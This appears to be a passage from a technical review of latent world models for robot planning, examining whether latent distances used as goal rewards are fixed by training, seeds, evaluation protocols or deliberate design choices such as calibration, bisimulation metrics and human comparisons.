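Most identifiability theorems compare models that fit the data exactly equally well. Trained networks only come close to the optimum, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that coming close is not enough. They study models that give label y for input x the probability

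p(y|x) = exp(f(x)ᵀg(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)ᵀg(y′)),

where the sum runs over all labels y′. Image classifiers, language models and some contrastive methods have this form, but autoencoders and LeWM do not. If two such models give identical probabilities and their vectors span the latent space, an invertible linear map relates their latents. If the probabilities are only almost identical, there may be no such map.

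The proof swaps labels. For example, suppose a classifier with two latents identifies which of four trays holds a puck. It places images of trays A, B, C and D at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and each tray's label vector g has length ρ and points in the same direction as its images. A second classifier swaps both the images and the label vectors of B and C, and no linear map turns one classifier's latents into the other's. If the goal is tray A, tray B is at distance 1.41 and tray C at distance 2 in the first classifier, and these distances are reversed in the second.

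At ρ = 10, both classifiers give the correct tray a probability of 0.9999, and the KL divergence between their predictions is about 0.0005. As ρ grows, the divergence approaches zero, but the image latents don't change. In Nielsen and colleagues' own simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. A similarity score that equals 1 for linearly related latents never rose above 0.001.

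The KL divergence barely registers the swap because it gives unlikely labels little weight. For an image of tray A, the first classifier considers B about 22,000 times as likely as C, and the second considers C 22,000 times as likely as B, but all these probabilities are tiny. Nielsen and colleagues therefore define a distance that compares log probabilities. Its main term for a label y is

√Var[ log p(y|x)/ψ(y) − log p′(y|x)/ψ′(y) ],

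with the variance taken over inputs. The scale ψ(y) is the standard deviation of the first model's log probability of y relative to a reference label, and ψ′(y) is the same for the second model. The full distance is the largest such term over the labels, or the largest of some similar terms that compare inputs and scales.

If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the two sets of latents is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of latent coordinates. The bound is informative only when it is below 1, which requires ε below 0.25 for two latents and below 0.0026 for 192. The dissimilarity measure is also unaffected by linear maps, so the state closest to a goal could differ between the two models even if the dissimilarity were zero.

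Trained classifiers showed a similar effect. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks with two latents on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Two runs had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but one placed trucks between cars and ships and the other between cars and horses. The runs' predictions also differed, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, so this pair shows only that equal performance doesn't guarantee similar latents.

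Nelson and colleagues also allow for small differences, but in the latents rather than the loss. Their guarantee covers only runs that reach the minimum of the loss, not those that stop slightly above it. In their experiments with autoencoders, hyperparameters and regularisation affected how closely separate runs agreed, as the theory predicts.

### Training again with another seed

The most direct evidence on distances comes from Syrota and colleagues, who retrained VAEs with different seeds and found that the Euclidean distances between latents varied. Those VAEs encoded digits, clothes and faces, not robot scenes.

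For world models, the evidence is mostly success rates, usually from a single training run. *VIScore* (Wu, Balestriero and Levine, 2026) instead reports results from three training seeds per configuration. Its VIS-WM is LeWM with SIGReg replaced by VISReg, which separately penalizes the mean, variance and shape of the latent distribution. With the usual set of test goals, VIS-WM averaged 98% success on PushT with a spread of 2 points, and 79% on Reacher with a spread of 6.

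New evaluation seeds, which changed the test goals, had effects of similar size. The average fell from 98% to 92% on PushT and from 77% to 70% on OGBench-Cube, and rose from 79% to 82% on Reacher. Wu and colleagues conclude that a single evaluation seed is not enough to show that one method is better than another.

Many experiments described as "multi-seed" don't vary the encoder. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran each trained model with five planner seeds in *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*. In an appendix to *Fast LeWorldModel*, Gao and Xu (2026) repeated the evaluation of LeWM with seven seeds and got an average of 81.2% over the four tasks, compared with 85.8% for the original seed. A small spread in such tests doesn't show whether another training run would produce the same distances.

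Published success rates for LeWM differ widely (in per cent):

| Study | TwoRoom | Reacher | PushT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maes and colleagues | 87 | 86 | 96 |
| Wu and colleagues, new test goals | 90 | 82 | 91 |
| Wang and colleagues, five planner seeds | 94 | 67 | 81 |

These studies differ in training settings, test goals and planner seeds, so the 19-point gap on Reacher has no single explanation.

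### Architecture, batch size and loss weights

Nielsen and colleagues trained networks with two latents on an artificial classification task, using 20 seeds at each hidden-layer width from 16 to 256, and kept the runs with over 90% accuracy. In wider networks, latents from different seeds were more similar, and the similarity varied less between pairs of runs. This suggests that large encoders may vary less between seeds than the theory allows, though the inputs in this experiment were only points in a plane.

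Using a frozen encoder's latent distance to reward robots goes back at least to VIP (Ma and colleagues, 2022), whose encoder learned from videos of people. *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver and colleagues, 2025) compared design choices for JEPA world models by planning success. Zhang and Li trained a predictor for each of five frozen encoders, the image model DINOv2 and four versions of the video model V-JEPA. They then compared how the five models ranked the same sets of 32 action sequences.

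On PushT, all five encoders did worse on average than a random choice. On a Meta-World task in which an arm reaches past a wall, four did. V-JEPA 1 was the exception, but it never ranked the best sequence first, and in 743 of 750 sets it ranked doing nothing first. Each encoder was trained only once, and the encoders differed in size, training data and objective, so the comparison cannot show whether architecture or latent size caused the results.

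It also combines errors in the distance with errors in the predictor. In a related test of the released JEPA-WM model on PushT, the top-ranked sequence was the best one in 2.4% of sets, compared with 5.8% expected by chance. This rose to 20.7% when Zhang and Li used the images that the actions actually produced. But it was still 18.3% when they replaced the goal with one from another set, so the best sequence was often easy to pick without knowing the goal.

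Two LeWM models with the same architecture ranked actions differently. Zhang and Li took 500 moments from expert PushT recordings and, for each one, mixed the expert's next actions with 31 alternatives. The expert's actions had the lowest latent distance in 69.6% of cases with the released LeWM and 85.0% with one that Zhang and Li trained for 50 epochs. The two rankings must therefore have differed on whether the expert's actions came first in at least 15% of cases. However, the models' training differed in more than the seed, and the ranking also depends on the predictor.

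Loss weights can greatly affect planning success. With equal weights on VISReg's three penalties, success on Reacher was 78%. Doubling the weight on the shape of the distribution and halving the other two cut it to 12%. The target is the same Gaussian distribution of latents in both settings, so the target alone does not determine how well the model plans. Kang and colleagues also changed success rates by letting the latents' variances differ.

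Batch size also affects VISReg. Even a batch drawn from a perfect Gaussian doesn't match the target exactly, so the penalty never reaches zero, though the remaining penalty shrinks as the batch grows. When Wu and colleagues raised the batch size from 128 to 512, the success rate for pushing shapes not seen in training rose from 77.4% to 82.0%. Neither test measured how much the latent distances themselves had changed.

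### The LeWM reproduction

Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, retrained LeWM on TwoRoom four times with the same seed but different settings. LeWM's predictor takes actions in blocks of five, but the early runs gave it only one action from each block. The correct convention is in LeWM's code but not in its configuration files. After Singh corrected this and the scaling of pixels and actions, the prediction error on held-out recordings was 36 times lower.

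The correction hardly affected how well a linear formula could read the dot's position from the latents (R² of 0.998 before and 0.997 after). But it changed the effective number of directions in which the latents vary,

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. This rose from 18.6 to 67.8, out of a maximum of 192. Euclidean distance adds up the differences in all these directions, so two encoders that are equally good at encoding position can still disagree about which position is closest.

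The wall's effect on latent distance also seems to have changed. In one early model, positions in different rooms were 1.79 times as far apart in latent space as positions in the same room with the same straight-line separation. In Singh's other paper, squared latent distance in the corrected model was about 4% smaller across the wall. The two measurements used different samples, so the comparison is rough.

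A model can give different distances even when its weights are fixed. Part of LeWM's encoder divides its values by a standard deviation calculated from a running average kept during training. In Singh's models, these averages were out of date. Recomputing them with the same weights raised the corrected model's effective number of directions from 16.5 to 67.8. In another model, whose averages were already nearly right, the same repair changed the prediction error by less than 2% but changed the outcome of 7 of 50 planning episodes.

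Singh then compared three models on the same 50 episodes, giving each agent 50 steps to reach its goal:

| Model | Success, goals 25 steps away | Success, goals 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Early reproduction | 78% | 54% |
| Released LeWM weights | 84% | 12% |
| Corrected reproduction | 94% | 20% |

The early reproduction did worst on near goals, but the differences there could be chance. It did best on distant goals, by a margin too large to be chance.

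A carefully designed experiment had the same problem. Before running it, Singh published a plan to compare 110 goals in the dot's own room with 110 equally distant goals in the other room. An early model reached 79.1% of the same-room goals and 40.0% of the other-room goals, as expected if latent distance ignores walls. After Singh corrected the scale of the planner's actions, the same model reached 74.5% and 61.8%. The corrected model reached 14.5% and 20.9%, which reverses the difference, though this may be due to chance. Its low overall success makes it hard to compare with the early model, but the original result was clearly not a general property of LeWM.

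The choice of goals had the largest effect. The released weights succeeded in 84% of episodes when the goal was the recorded image 25 steps later. They succeeded in 8% when the goal was the target the recorded policy had been heading for, although the agent had three times as many steps. The starting states, encoder and distance formula were the same in both cases.

### How search and replanning hide a poor distance

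*Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) changed only how the planner proposes actions, keeping the models, the planning objective and the amount of computation fixed. The models tested take actions as input in blocks, usually of five. The standard planner samples each action independently, so the variations largely cancel within a block, and the average of five actions has only a fifth of the variance of one. The paper's planner instead samples one action per block and repeats it.

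The new search cut failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes. The original search therefore caused at least 55% of the original failures, although sampling error means the true share could be as low as 38%. In a navigation task called Wall, the new search removed 11 of DINO-WM's 13 failures, while replacing its predictor with a newer one removed only 2. Comparisons of encoders by success rate can easily pick up such differences in search and predictor.

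Replanning also compensates for a poor latent distance. Zhang and Li found that JEPA-WM succeeded in about 90% of PointMaze episodes when it replanned after each block of actions, whether the search was small or large. With the small search and no replanning, it succeeded in only 61.8%, often because the planner, choosing by latent distance, rejected a plan that would have worked.

A network can also rank plans better without raising the agent's success rate. Zhang and Li trained a network to rank PointMaze plans by estimated steps to the goal, and it halved the average regret on a fixed set of plans. But when it chose among the plans that a planner had found, the agent succeeded in 28 of 48 episodes, compared with 33 without it. How similarly two encoders rank states therefore doesn't determine how similar their success rates are.

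### Do separately trained networks converge?

Despite this variation, networks trained in different ways often develop similar latents. Nelson and colleagues cite Huh and colleagues (2024), who argue that models are converging on a shared representation of the world (the Platonic representation hypothesis). If so, latent distances might be much more stable than the theorems guarantee.

The apparent agreement between two sets of latents depends on the similarity measure. Many studies use canonical correlation, which gives a perfect score to any two sets related by an invertible linear map, even if their distances differ. Nielsen and colleagues cite an argument by Kornblith and colleagues that a similarity measure should ignore only rotations and reflections. Such a measure is better suited to a Euclidean reward because rotations and reflections preserve distances.

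Measures based on nearest neighbours show less agreement. Balestriero and LeCun found this between image and text encoders, and Syrota and colleagues found it even between VAEs that differed only in their seed. Euclidean distances were similar overall across these VAEs, but an image's nearest neighbour often changed from one to another. Encoders that arrange images in broadly the same way can therefore lead a planner to different choices, because it picks the nearest image.

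### A test of rank agreement

A direct test would compare the rankings that separately trained encoders give to the same states:

1. Train ten encoders that differ only in their random seed. Then train further sets that each change one other thing, such as the number of latents, a loss weight or the recordings.
2. Choose a fixed set of goal images and, for each goal, a fixed set of states the agent could reach. Use real images of these states so that no predictor is involved.
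3. Rank the states by latent distance to each goal with every encoder, and compute the rank correlation for each pair of encoders.
4. For each pair, count the goals for which the closest state differs, and measure how much worse one choice is than the other by the task's own standard.

The test needs both the correlation and the count. Two encoders that rank 100 states identically except for swapping the closest two have a Spearman correlation of 0.99999 but choose different outcomes. If they instead agree on the order of the closest 50 and rank the other 50 in opposite orders, they choose the same outcome even though the correlation drops to 0.75.

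A useful control is to rank the states by latent distance to the wrong goal. If two encoders agree just as well on that ranking, their agreement may have little to do with the goal, as in Zhang and Li's PushT test.

Published experiments cover parts of this test. Syrota and colleagues counted how many nearest neighbours changed between VAEs, but they didn't use an agent or a task. Zhang and Li used five encoders to rank the same action sequences. They compared each ranking with the true outcomes but not with the other rankings, and they trained each model only once. Training ten LeWM encoders for TwoRoom would cost about sixty dollars at Singh's price of six dollars a run.

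## How much of the goal the designer fixes

Different encoders could all rank states in the same order by distance to the goal, and that order could still be wrong for the task. A distance needs information about the task to track it, and methods differ in where they get that information.

Suppose a robot arm has to push a puck onto a target. The goal photograph shows the puck on the target, the arm folded to one side and a lamp switched on. The designer cares a lot about the puck, a little about the arm and not at all about the lamp.

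### Bisimulation metrics

A bisimulation metric treats two states as close if they yield similar rewards and lead to similar states. Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, give a version for an agent with a fixed policy:

d(s, t) = |r(s) − r(t)| + γ W(P(s), P(t)).

Here r(s) is the reward in state s, and P(s) is the distribution of the next state. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over all ways of pairing the possible next states of s with those of t. d itself gives these distances, so the definition is recursive. If moves are deterministic, W is the distance between the two next states.

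For example, let the reward be 1 for every step with the puck on the target and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. The puck is on the target and stays there in state T, one push away in state N and two pushes away in state F. Then

d(N, T) = 1 + 0.9 d(T, T) = 1

d(F, N) = 0 + 0.9 d(N, T) = 0.9

d(F, T) = 1 + 0.9 d(N, T) = 1.9.

Two versions of T that differ only in the lamp always earn the same reward, so their distance equals 0.9 times itself and must be zero. The returns from T, N and F are 10, 9 and 8.1, so each distance here equals the difference in return, though in general it can be larger. A reward of −d(s, T) would therefore not depend on the lamp, and would be higher in states from which the puck reaches the target sooner.

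*Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) trains encoders whose latent distances match a bisimulation metric, so that the encoders discard information irrelevant to control.

### Why the definition is circular here

The formula requires the reward r, which the latent distance was meant to supply. A designer who already had r could train the agent on it directly.

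Using the latent distance itself as r does not help. Let r(s) = −d(s, g), and suppose that moves are deterministic and the agent stays at the goal g once it gets there. If s′ is the state after s, the formula gives

d(s, g) = d(s, g) + γ d(s′, g),

so d(s′, g) = 0. Every state that the agent can enter is then at distance zero from the goal, and the reward no longer distinguishes them.

Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, drop the reward term and compare states only by where they lead. They note that the loss is then zero if the encoder maps every state to the same point, so they add a penalty that keeps the latents spread out, except along the direction in which the image features vary most. In their maze images, that direction mainly reflects the background. The penalty and the data, rather than the task, therefore keep states apart.

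Their method makes planning less sensitive to the background. In PointMaze, DINO-WM succeeded in 80% of trials with the usual background, and changes to the scene's appearance lowered that rate by an average of 21.5% in relative terms. The new method started at 78% and lost nothing on average. But the arm's position affects what happens next just as the puck's does, so comparing transitions does not reveal that the designer cares more about the puck. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) builds a similar distance on what the agent can control, and the agent has the most control over its own arm.

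### A large test with the reward available

Learning the metric may add little even when the true reward is available. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested five such methods in 370 combinations of simulated task and distracting noise, giving every agent the true reward. SAC, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, was a strong competitor, as was DeepMDP, which adds only predictions of the next latent and the reward. The method from the 2020 paper did worst.

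Luo and colleagues also measured how well each encoder ignored distractions. They compared the average latent distance between random states (N) with the average distance between observations that differed only in noise (P), and computed

(N − P) / (N + P).

The score is 1 if noise never moves the latent and 0 if noise moves it as much as a change of state does. On six tasks, a separate encoder trained on the metric loss alone filtered out some noise, but less than an encoder trained to predict its own next latent. Adding the metric loss to the prediction loss generally brought no improvement.

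One reason may be that these methods only approximate the metric. For instance, they take rewards from stored past experience, although the definition refers to the current policy. The tests cover simulated control, mostly locomotion, and measure whether an encoder ignores noise, not whether it gives a puck and an arm the right relative importance.

### A reward for an exact match

Hansen-Estruch and colleagues avoid the circularity by giving a reward of 1 when the next state equals the goal and 0 otherwise. They define distance between state-goal pairs, so that two tasks are close if they require similar progress. After training, a user can specify a goal with an example from another scene, such as closing a drawer of a different colour.

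With such examples, the agent succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 28% for a VAE. With ordinary goal images, it did better than the VAE on a drawer task (53% versus 46%) but worse on one with a drawer and a button (44% versus 52%). When videos played in the background, it did better on both tasks.

But an exact match requires the arm and the lamp to match too, so this reward has the same weakness as a count of steps to the goal image. If the episode ends at the goal and γ = 0.9, a state with a misplaced puck and 8 steps left has a value of 0.9⁷ = 0.48, which is higher than the 0.9¹¹ = 0.31 for a state with the puck correctly placed and 12 steps of arm folding left. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues note the related limitation that the number of steps largely determines how close two tasks are.

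### Labels on named factors

A person can also tell the encoder which parts of the scene matter. In *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* (2020), a person labels pairs of images by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the door is open wider in the first image than in the second. Training on 256 or 512 labelled images produces an encoder with a separate latent for each factor. The user then lists the factors that matter, and the reward is minus the squared distance in only those latents. For the puck task, the user would list the puck's two coordinates and leave out the arm and the lamp.

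The method learned faster than RIG on simulated pushing, lifting and door-opening tasks, especially when lighting and colours varied. In the pushing tasks, its latent distance followed the true distance more closely than a VAE's did. But when the experimenters used this distance in an older method without changing that method's practice goals, it helped only slightly on the harder tasks. Much of the gain came from practising on more relevant goals.

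These labels don't fix the spacing of each factor. Any increasing function can rescale the door angle without changing which of two images shows the door open wider. Training also uses a standard Gaussian prior, so the spacing can depend on how common each door angle is in the images. If the user lists the arm as well as the puck, the labels also don't determine how much weight each gets.

### Calibration against the true state

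In a simulator, the true positions are available during training. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use them in SCALE, a method described in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*. SCALE adds a term to LeWM's loss that encourages correlation between squared latent distances and squared distances in the true state. The planner still receives only images.

The control was a LeWM trained to predict the true state from its latents. This training makes the state easy to read out but doesn't necessarily change the distances between latents. The table shows the rank correlation between latent and state distances, and success rates in per cent averaged over five search budgets.

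| Task | Correlation, LeWM | Correlation, control | Correlation, SCALE | Success, LeWM | Success, control | Success, SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 63.9 | 69.1 | 68.3 |
| Reacher | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 78.8 | 80.0 | 81.4 |
| Cube | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 64.3 | 68.4 | 70.8 |
| TwoRoom | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 82.5 | 83.3 | 92.7 |
| PointMaze | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 80.9 | 78.7 | 83.4 |

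SCALE raised the correlation on every task, while the control barely changed it. Success rates rose less, and on PushT the control succeeded slightly more often than SCALE. DINO-WM reached a correlation of 0.70 on PushT but succeeded only 51.7% of the time, partly because its predictions were much less accurate.

People chose the variables in the state distance that SCALE imitates by what the paper calls a "simple human prior". However, using the full simulator state instead changed success by at most 1.2 points in seven of eight comparisons. SCALE divides each variable by its standard deviation in the recordings, so the weights in this distance also come from the data.

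*SWIM* (Hu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) learns the weights from recorded actions. It trains a network to predict each action from the current state and the change in state that followed. A learned weight between 0 and 1 scales each variable's change before it enters the network, and a penalty pushes these weights down. Variables that help identify the action keep large weights. The learned weights then replace SCALE's equal ones.

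This raised the success rate by about one percentage point on average across five tasks. In the single-cube task, the five largest weights went to the height of the robot's hand, three measures of its joint angles and the height of the cube. *Supervise What Decides Success* reports that the tolerance for success in LeWM's version of this task applies only to the cube's position. The robot's own position is often what best reveals its actions, but it may be a minor part of the goal.

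SWIM comes with a theorem about the cost of wrong weights. Its bound on the planner's error includes the term

R² Σₖ |gₖ − gₖ⁰|,

where gₖ is the learned weight of variable k, gₖ⁰ its weight in the task and R the largest difference from the goal in any variable. This term stays positive if the weights are wrong, even if predictions are perfect and latent distances match the learned state distance exactly.

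### Comparisons of outcomes

People can supply the missing weight by comparing whole outcomes. Suppose the penalty for an outcome is p² + wa², where p and a are the puck's and the arm's errors in centimetres and w is the unknown weight. If a person would rather have the arm 10 cm off than the puck 1 cm off, then 100w < 1, so w is below 0.01. If they would also rather have the puck 1 cm off than the arm 20 cm off, then 400w > 1, so w is above 0.0025, and the two answers together narrow it to a factor of four.

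Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed in 2017 that human comparisons of behavior can train a reward directly. People watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one, and about 900 of these choices were enough to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The experiment didn't use a goal image, but the same kind of comparison could set the weights in a latent distance. The designer would have to collect new comparisons for tasks with different priorities.

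### Is there a neutral similarity?

Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem, from the 1960s, shows that counting shared properties can't provide a distance that measures how alike two states are in general, so counting them doesn't avoid these questions.

If three binary features describe the robot's scene (whether the puck is on the target, whether the arm is folded and whether the lamp is on), there are 2³ = 8 possible states. A property here is anything that can be true or false of a state, including combinations such as "the puck is on the target or the lamp is off". Each property corresponds to the set of states where it is true, so there are 2⁸ = 256 properties, including the two trivial ones that hold always or never.

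Two different states share a property if its set contains both. Each of the other six states can be in the set or not, so every pair of states shares 2⁶ = 64 properties. The goal state therefore shares as many properties with the state in which only the lamp differs as with the state in which all three features differ. The first of these seems more similar to the goal only if the three original features count for more than their combinations.

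Nelson Goodman makes a similar point in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972). At an airport, an onlooker may compare bags by shape and colour, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by destination. Which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why. Goodman concludes that saying two things are similar is uninformative until one says in what respect.

A common reply is that some properties count more towards similarity than others. W. V. Quine argued in "Natural Kinds" (1969) that natural selection has given animals a sense of similarity that works for prediction, since those that generalised badly tended to die young. David Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others, regardless of anyone's interests. The machine learning version of the reply is that networks learn some features far more easily than others, and that convergence between separately trained networks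 might show that those features reflect the structure of the world.

This reply does weaken the argument from counting. A puck's position is a better basis for prediction than an arbitrary combination of puck and lamp, so there is good reason for an encoder to represent it. But the arm's position is just as natural a property, and physics doesn't determine how many centimetres of arm error are as bad as one centimetre of puck error. Usefulness can determine this only relative to a purpose, which the designer has to supply.

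### The argument from arbitrariness

The claim that nobody chose part of the agent's goal rests on four premises:

1. The agent's reward is a latent distance.
2. Training leaves that distance partly open.
3. The open part affects which states are closer to the goal.
4. A different order of states leads to different behaviour.

If all four are true, part of what the agent pursues depends on something that no person selected.

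A designer can make the first premise false by rewarding success through a separate detector and using latent distance only as a shaping potential or an exploration bonus.

The identifiability theorems for LeJEPA in a Gaussian world and for geodesic distances in autoencoders are reasons to doubt the second premise. Convergence between networks would be another reason, if it extended to distances.

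The third premise fails if the latent space can be changed only by rotation, reflection and uniform scaling. It holds for a plain autoencoder, where reparametrizing the latent space can produce any ranking of finitely many states by distance to the goal.

When only the final state counts, the fourth premise is open to the exact-goal objection that a perfect search ends at a reachable goal under any of these distances. The argument's conclusion can also be avoided if every distance consistent with training has distance monotonicity.

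One can also accept all four premises and reject the conclusion. A designer who trains ten encoders and keeps the one whose agent most often gets the puck onto the target has chosen among the open possibilities, at least where they affect that success rate. And if the designer doesn't care where the arm ends up, the random seed can determine its position without affecting anything the designer cares about.

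The argument therefore holds only for some systems, such as a plain autoencoder whose agent must choose between near misses and whose results nobody checks. Refuting the second premise doesn't show that the designer chose the distance, because with inverse-covariance weighting, training can determine the distance completely without anyone intending the result.

### Three ways a distance gets settled

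A feature of the latent distance can be fixed in three ways. The training objective may leave it open, so that the random seed or the optimiser determines it. The objective and data may determine it without anyone intending that. Or a designer may fix it on purpose, which is the only case where someone makes a choice about the goal.

A single training decision can have all three kinds of effect. The table groups these effects by kind for the puck task, with an encoder trained like LeWM's but with colour jitter added.

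| Decision | Fixed on purpose | Fixed without anyone intending it | Left open by the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal image | The puck belongs on the target | The lamp should be on | – |
| Distance formula | A perfect match gets the highest reward | Every latent direction counts equally | – |
| Loss | The latents don't collapse | Errors in directions that vary little in the data count for more | Changes to the latents that leave the loss the same |
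| Augmentations | The table's colour doesn't count | The puck's colour doesn't count either | – |
| Data | The recordings show the arm pushing the puck | How many centimetres of arm error equal one of puck error | – |
| Architecture | The planner is fast enough | A latent that is too small leaves out the puck | Which of the equally good encoders is easiest to reach |
| Seed | – | – | Which of them this run reaches |

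SIGReg's designers chose its penalty deliberately, but not for the weights it gives to a puck and an arm. As Kang and colleagues point out, the case for equal variances came from theory about how well simple readouts work on the latents, which did not address whether distances between latents suit a planner.

Training encoders with several seeds can show where the objective doesn't determine how states are ranked, because the encoders may rank them differently. It can't reveal a weighting that the loss and the data impose, because every run reproduces it. To find such a weighting, the designer has to move the puck and the arm known distances from their goal positions and check which error increases the latent distance more.

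Whether an effect is intended also depends on what the designer knows. If designers measure how far the puck and the arm move in the recordings, work out the resulting weights and decide that they suit the task, they have chosen those weights, even if the encoder is the same as it would have been without these checks.
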